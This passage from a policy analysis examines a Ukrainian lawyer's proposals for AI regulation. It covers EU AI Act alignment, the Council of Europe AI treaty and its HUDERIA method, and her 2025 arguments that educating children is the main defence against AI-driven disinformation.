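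A Ukrainian copy of the Act would therefore add little to the burden on companies that already sell to the EU. The new costs would fall mainly on companies that sell in Ukraine but not in the EU. The objection is strongest for these companies, especially the small ones, which would have to pay for documentation before they had any European revenue.

Petriv and Spesyvtseva's combined approach partly addresses this. Voluntary standards give small companies time, and narrow laws can deal with urgent problems such as deepfakes without regulating every chatbot. But they also want the Act's risk classes and provider duties in Ukrainian law, and they do not say when these should become compulsory, whether small companies should get lighter terms, or what compliance would cost. A voluntary first stage would therefore do little to reassure a critic worried about the final law.

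Another objection is that European rules were designed for peaceful uses of AI and do not reflect the challenges of war, an expert's view that the Ukrainian news site Status reported in August 2026. The Act's exclusion for defence removes much of this problem, since the Act would not restrict a drone that only the army uses. The problem remains for products sold to both military and civilian customers, as many Ukrainian ones will be if the government succeeds in turning wartime technology into exports. The face-matching company would need to document its system for civilian use even though the army had used it for years.

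### What Ukraine has done since

The ministry released a draft national strategy in March 2026, in *The Path to AI Development by 2030*, and revised it in June. The June draft, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, takes the same general direction as the 2025 paper. It provides for voluntary tools in 2026–2028, then an AI law and a single digital regulator in 2028–2030. Ukraine would classify AI systems by risk as the EU does, with adjustments for martial law, defence and the state's limited resources.

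The ministry departed from some of the paper's more specific proposals. Its draft standards policy relies on European standards instead of the NIST framework, and at least 10 are to be adopted by December 2028. This makes sense for a country that wants its certificates to count in the EU. The ministry also rules out new parallel institutions and will extend the powers of existing digital officials, which leaves no place for the proposed coordination council. The draft requires human control over AI in public services, but in defence the ministry expects wide use of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems by 2030, which fits poorly with the paper's proposed ban on full autonomy in critical scenarios.

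Shared computing has made more progress. The ministry is developing an "AI Factory" with Nvidia, and the draft strategy sets a target of 1,000 organisations using subsidised or shared computing by 2030. Total capacity for AI would rise from 0.1 to 50 petaflops (a measure of calculations per second), but about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, could supply that. That capacity would help university teams adapt existing models, but training a large model from scratch would need far more.

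The paper also gives advice on regulatory sandboxes, where Ukraine has had some practical results. In an EU sandbox, companies may reuse personal data for certain projects in the public interest if they keep the data in a separate environment, control access, monitor the risks and delete the data afterwards. A company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith is protected from fines. The paper presents Ukraine's own sandbox as a step towards applying the AI Act, but notes that it needs clear legal rules on data and testing. In its first year, the sandbox received 90 applications and 23 experts audited 15 products, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*. Ukraine has no AI fines yet, so for now companies in its sandbox gain mainly expert advice.

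Petriv and Spesyvtseva wrote that each EU member state had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The EU has since amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which appears to have moved this deadline to August 2027. More importantly, the Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Kaprytsia notes that the Act's transparency duties, including the labelling of deepfakes, still start on 2 August 2026. Zakon i Biznes reported that companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking them. If Ukraine copies these duties, they will cover much of what Petriv and Spesyvtseva wanted from the Electoral Code.

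The delay supports their advice to approach the AI Act gradually. If Ukraine had written the original dates into law, its companies would have faced stricter duties than their European competitors. The delay also brings the EU's timetable close to Ukraine's, under which binding rules begin around 2028.

Ukraine is less free to choose which AI rules to adopt than it was when the paper was written. According to SUD.UA, the European Commission included AI rules among its accession conditions in March 2026, and in April Ukraine approved a national programme that requires a separate AI law. A working group of more than 100 people, including members of parliament, officials, civil-society groups and experts, first met in June to discuss the bill's concept and structure.

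The ministry's draft action plan sets December 2026 as the deadline for sending a bill to the Cabinet. A draft law "On Artificial Intelligence", with a scope much like the AI Act's, had already appeared on a Ukrainian legal website in May, but there is no sign that anyone registered it in parliament. In September the IT Ukraine Association said the legislation was still being prepared. Roman Kyslyi, who heads AI at the ministry's centre of excellence, said at the time that the ministry would first help companies adapt to the AI Act and "only then" adopt a law. No official bill appears to have reached parliament by early December.

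The regulator is further behind. An earlier draft by the Ministry of Digital Transformation set a June 2027 deadline for the regulator's bill, and the June 2026 version moved the deadline to June 2028. If parliament passes the AI law quickly, companies could have duties before anyone can enforce them.

Petriv has no documented part in the bill. Published accounts of the working group do not name her, but it had more than 100 participants, so this does not rule her out. Her seat on the AI committee would give her another way to contribute. The ministry's consultation report on the strategy records comments from only one organisation, the telecoms association TELAS. The overlap between her paper and the government's plans is poor evidence of influence, because the ministry had committed to gradual alignment with the AI Act in 2023, two years before she and Spesyvtseva recommended it.

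## Her work on the Council of Europe treaty, disinformation and AI education

Petriv also proposed amendments to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding treaty on AI. The treaty is much shorter and more general than the AI Act, and mostly lets states choose how to meet its aims.

### What states agree to

The treaty the Council of Europe (2024) adopted covers AI systems from design to retirement. States that join must ensure that their public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also uphold principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. If an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights, that person must be able to get enough information to challenge the decision and complain to a competent authority.

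States must also ensure that risks are assessed and reduced, and consider whether to suspend or ban some uses. The treaty itself bans no uses and sets no fines. The main check on governments is that they report what they have done to a conference of the parties.

The treaty requires states to promote digital literacy and to protect people's ability to form opinions freely, two duties close to Petriv's later public work. Maria Nordström, a Swedish official who helped negotiate the treaty, has explained that the second duty can include measures against foreign interference and disinformation. The treaty would do little to stop Russian campaigns at their source, because Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022 and has not signed. It also does not cover national defence.

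### How the CAI drafted it, and what Petriv proposed

The CAI began work in 2022 and finished the draft in March 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024. The negotiators included the Council of Europe's member states, the EU and several other countries, such as the US and Japan. Civil-society groups, companies and academics could attend plenary meetings as observers and comment on drafts. But from early 2023, governments negotiated the wording in a drafting group that excluded observers, so an organisation like CEDEM needed a government to take up its proposals.

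CEDEM credits Petriv with amendments to strengthen legal protection throughout an AI system's lifecycle. The earlier stages matter because the cause of an injustice may arise long before the harm. For example, if a public employment service rejects an applicant because of biased training data, rules that cover only the final decision apply after the bias has entered the system.

The Council of Europe says her proposals concerned transparency, accountability and inclusive oversight. They drew on Ukraine's experience of hybrid threats, meaning attacks that combine military force with tools such as hacking and disinformation. She submitted them at CAI expert meetings with support from a Council of Europe project on media freedom in Ukraine.

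The amendments do not appear to be public, and neither organisation says which articles she wanted to change, so the amendments' effect on the final treaty cannot be traced. The treaty does address transparency, accountability and oversight, but the OECD's 2019 principles had already addressed much of this, so the treaty's resemblance to her proposals is weak evidence that they succeeded.

### Ukraine has signed but not ratified

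Deputy minister Oleksandr Bornyakov signed the treaty for Ukraine on 15 May 2025, according to the IT Ukraine Association's *Ukraine Signed Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025). Ukraine had not ratified it by October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026.

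The treaty is not in force anywhere. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so ratification by the EU would not count toward those three. A vote by Ukraine's parliament would not be enough on its own to bring the treaty into force, although Komersant Ukrainian's *Security and transparency* (2025) reported that it would.

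Ukraine has signed the Council of Europe treaty but not ratified it. Legally, it only has to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, so nobody can yet hold a Ukrainian authority to the treaty's detailed duties. In *Integration of AI into the Justice System of Ukraine* (Bernaziuk, 2026), a Supreme Court judge describes the signature as an undertaking that public-sector AI will not undermine judicial independence, access to justice or privacy, which is a fair account of what Ukraine intends.

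The treaty lets states apply its principles directly to private companies, as Norway has declared it will, or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the latter, which leaves room for voluntary measures such as the companies' code. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally and wanted states to apply it fully to both. A second declaration excludes Russian-occupied territory until Ukraine regains control of it.

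### HUDERIA, the treaty's companion method

The treaty requires risk assessments but does not prescribe a method. In November 2024 the CAI adopted HUDERIA to provide one, which states may adapt or replace. It has four stages, followed by regular review. A regional authority could use it, for example, to assess a proposed AI system for ranking displaced families' housing applications.

The authority starts with a context-based risk analysis. It looks at the system's purpose, how the developer built it and where officials will use it, then decides whether the risks justify a full assessment. Software that schedules lift repairs might not need one. The housing system would need one because a mistake could leave a family without shelter.

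The next step is stakeholder engagement, in which the authority talks to displaced families and the organisations that help them. They might point out that many people lost their documents when they fled. A developer could easily have treated missing documents as a sign of an unreliable application.

In the risk and impact assessment, the authority then judges how serious each harm would be, how many people it would affect, how likely it is and whether it would be reversible. For example, a family wrongly placed at the bottom of the list might spend the winter in a school gym, which correcting the ranking in spring would not undo.

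In the last stage, the authority draws up a mitigation plan. It should first try to avoid the harm, for example by no longer marking families down for missing papers. If it cannot, it reduces the harm and provides a remedy, such as an appeal to an official who can change the ranking. It repeats the assessment when circumstances change, for example if a new evacuation brings in thousands of applicants unlike those in the training data. The ministry's guidance for developers follows much the same order and counts monitoring as a fifth step.

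Petriv and Spesyvtseva recommended HUDERIA for Ukraine alongside the American NIST framework. In Norway in June 2025, Petriv listed HUDERIA among the tools that let Ukraine act without waiting for a law. Ukraine would also need a method like it if it ratified the treaty, which is another good reason to adopt it. HUDERIA also gives the people affected a larger role than a mainly technical risk check would, which matters because even months of software testing might not have shown the housing authority why the documents were missing.

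### What she argued in Norway

Petriv spoke on 25 June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting, in Lillestrøm. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #16 AI and Disinformation Countering the Threats to Democratic Dialogue* (2025) is a transcript of the session, which the Council of Europe organised. It is the fullest record of her own views on disinformation, since her longer publications are joint work. The Council of Europe lists her on a panel about equality and inclusion, but the speaker list in Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #245 Advancing Equality and Inclusion in AI* does not include her.

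She began with Ukraine's voluntary measures. She said people in Ukraine and abroad could check how the companies were applying their code, although the companies do not have to publish their reports. But most of her argument was about children, who in her view can both fall victim to disinformation and spread it.

Her main example was Matryoshka, a Russian disinformation campaign. She said its makers had used a Ukrainian refugee girl's face in a deepfake that showed her complaining about American schools. The purpose was to create distrust of Ukrainian refugees abroad. Petriv also said disinformation was increasingly a form of bullying in schools.

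Petriv concluded that adults should teach children how AI works instead of banning them from using it. Otherwise, she said, "somebody else will teach them how to think". At the end of the session she added that propaganda is also aimed at people who will vote in later elections. A child who was ten in 2025 will be old enough to vote in 2033, so a false belief about refugees can become established years before it affects an election.

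She favoured teaching children through an AI companion, which she thought they would find easier to understand than lectures or moral lessons. She said her own startup was working on this, so she has a commercial interest in the idea. It impressed David Caswell, a fellow panellist who works on AI in journalism.

The method also has a practical weakness, because a companion that confidently confirms a false story teaches the child the opposite of what Petriv intended. Another speaker, Chine Labbé of NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, said its monthly audits found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about 26% of the time. Models have improved since then, but a companion that teaches children to question the news has to be more reliable than those chatbots were.

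Mikko Salo, an audience member from a Finnish digital literacy service, asked at what age children should learn about AI, since they first need to be able to think for themselves. Petriv did not give an age, but said that children already use AI very young and should start with how algorithms work. She pointed to school programmes in Estonia and Ukraine. When the moderator asked how to motivate companies to regulate themselves, she said that people involved in policy should press those offering services to children to act ethically, but she did not explain why a company would agree. According to the Council of Europe, she recognised that incentives for self-regulation were weak.

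### Is education the best defence?

According to the Council of Europe, Petriv stressed that education remains the most effective defence against algorithmic manipulation. There is good evidence that education helps. Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues tested a four-month course in a field experiment with about 13,500 pupils in 583 villages in Bihar, India (*Countering Misinformation Early*, 2025). Pupils who took the course became better at telling true information from false. The effect persisted four months later and extended to political claims, although the course had been about health. Their parents also improved, which supports Petriv's view that children influence what spreads around them.

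In a wider review, *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024), Guanxiong Huang and colleagues combined 49 experiments and also found a clear average benefit. Courses with several sessions worked better than single sessions, so an occasional guest lecture probably achieves much less than regular school lessons.

Neither study shows that education is the *most* effective defence, because neither compares it with alternatives such as removing fake accounts or making chatbots more accurate. Conditions for a course in Bihar also differ from those in wartime Ukraine, where a hostile state keeps changing its methods.

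Some of those methods bypass the reader's judgement. Labbé described a network of about 140 pro-Kremlin sites that publish over three million items a year and have almost no readers. The sites are meant to fill search results so that chatbots will repeat their claims. A pupil can learn to distrust an odd-looking website, but a chatbot may present the same claim in a neat paragraph without the warning signs. Jun Baek, from a youth privacy group, told the panel that it is hard to counter a problem of this size with education alone and asked how to give AI companies reasons to be truthful.

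Teaching suspicion also has a downside. Nordström asked whether society benefits when people question all information, and worried that warnings about AI could further erode trust. A lesson has failed if it makes pupils reject a genuine air-raid warning as readily as a fake video. The Bihar researchers measured the right skill, the ability to tell real information from fake.

The case for education is stronger if it rests on what Ukraine can do by itself. Petriv complained that foreign platforms carrying propaganda operate in Ukraine without oversight. According to a July 2025 CEDEM handbook that she wrote with three others, platforms have ignored the Ukrainian media regulator because it has no jurisdiction over them. Ukraine cannot use the EU's enforcement powers until it joins, in 2030 at the earliest by the handbook's estimate. Ukraine already controls its schools, so education may be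 the most available defence, which is a more modest claim than the one Petriv made.

### Her teaching and the handbook for journalists

CEDEM says Petriv has given lectures and training to journalists, civil-society groups, officials, teachers and young people. She has also lectured for UNESCO to secondary-school pupils and teachers. CEDEM gives no dates or syllabuses for this work. In 2025 the Council of Europe announced that she would help train early-career Ukrainian journalists in the ethics and law of using AI. There appears to be no published evaluation of any of this teaching.

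The handbook, *Медіа майбутнього* ("Media of the future"), gives a better idea of what journalists learn. CEDEM wrote it for the training it runs with International Media Support, a Danish organisation. The chapters are unsigned, so Petriv may not have written the ones on AI, although they cover her field.

Like the ministry's media guidelines, they call for labelling and human control. They also advise newsrooms to check every fact in AI-assisted material, adopt an AI policy and explain to readers how to recognise generated content. The handbook applies its labelling rule to one of its own diagrams, with a caption stating that ChatGPT helped to make it.

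Another chapter recommends "prebunking", which means warning people about a deception before they meet it. In March 2022, Ukrainian military intelligence and the media warned the public that Russia might release a deepfake of President Zelenskyy surrendering. Such warnings can teach adults as well as pupils within days, but they depend on someone knowing about the deception in advance, and newsrooms will rarely have an intelligence service's warning to publish.

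The AI chapters are less careful in places. They describe machine translation as accurate enough for newsrooms to publish in several languages at once without losing meaning. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to check everything, because an editor who cannot read one of those languages cannot do the final check. The handbook covers American law better than the paper Petriv published with Spesyvtseva a month later, since it includes the Texas election deepfake law, which is missing from the paper.
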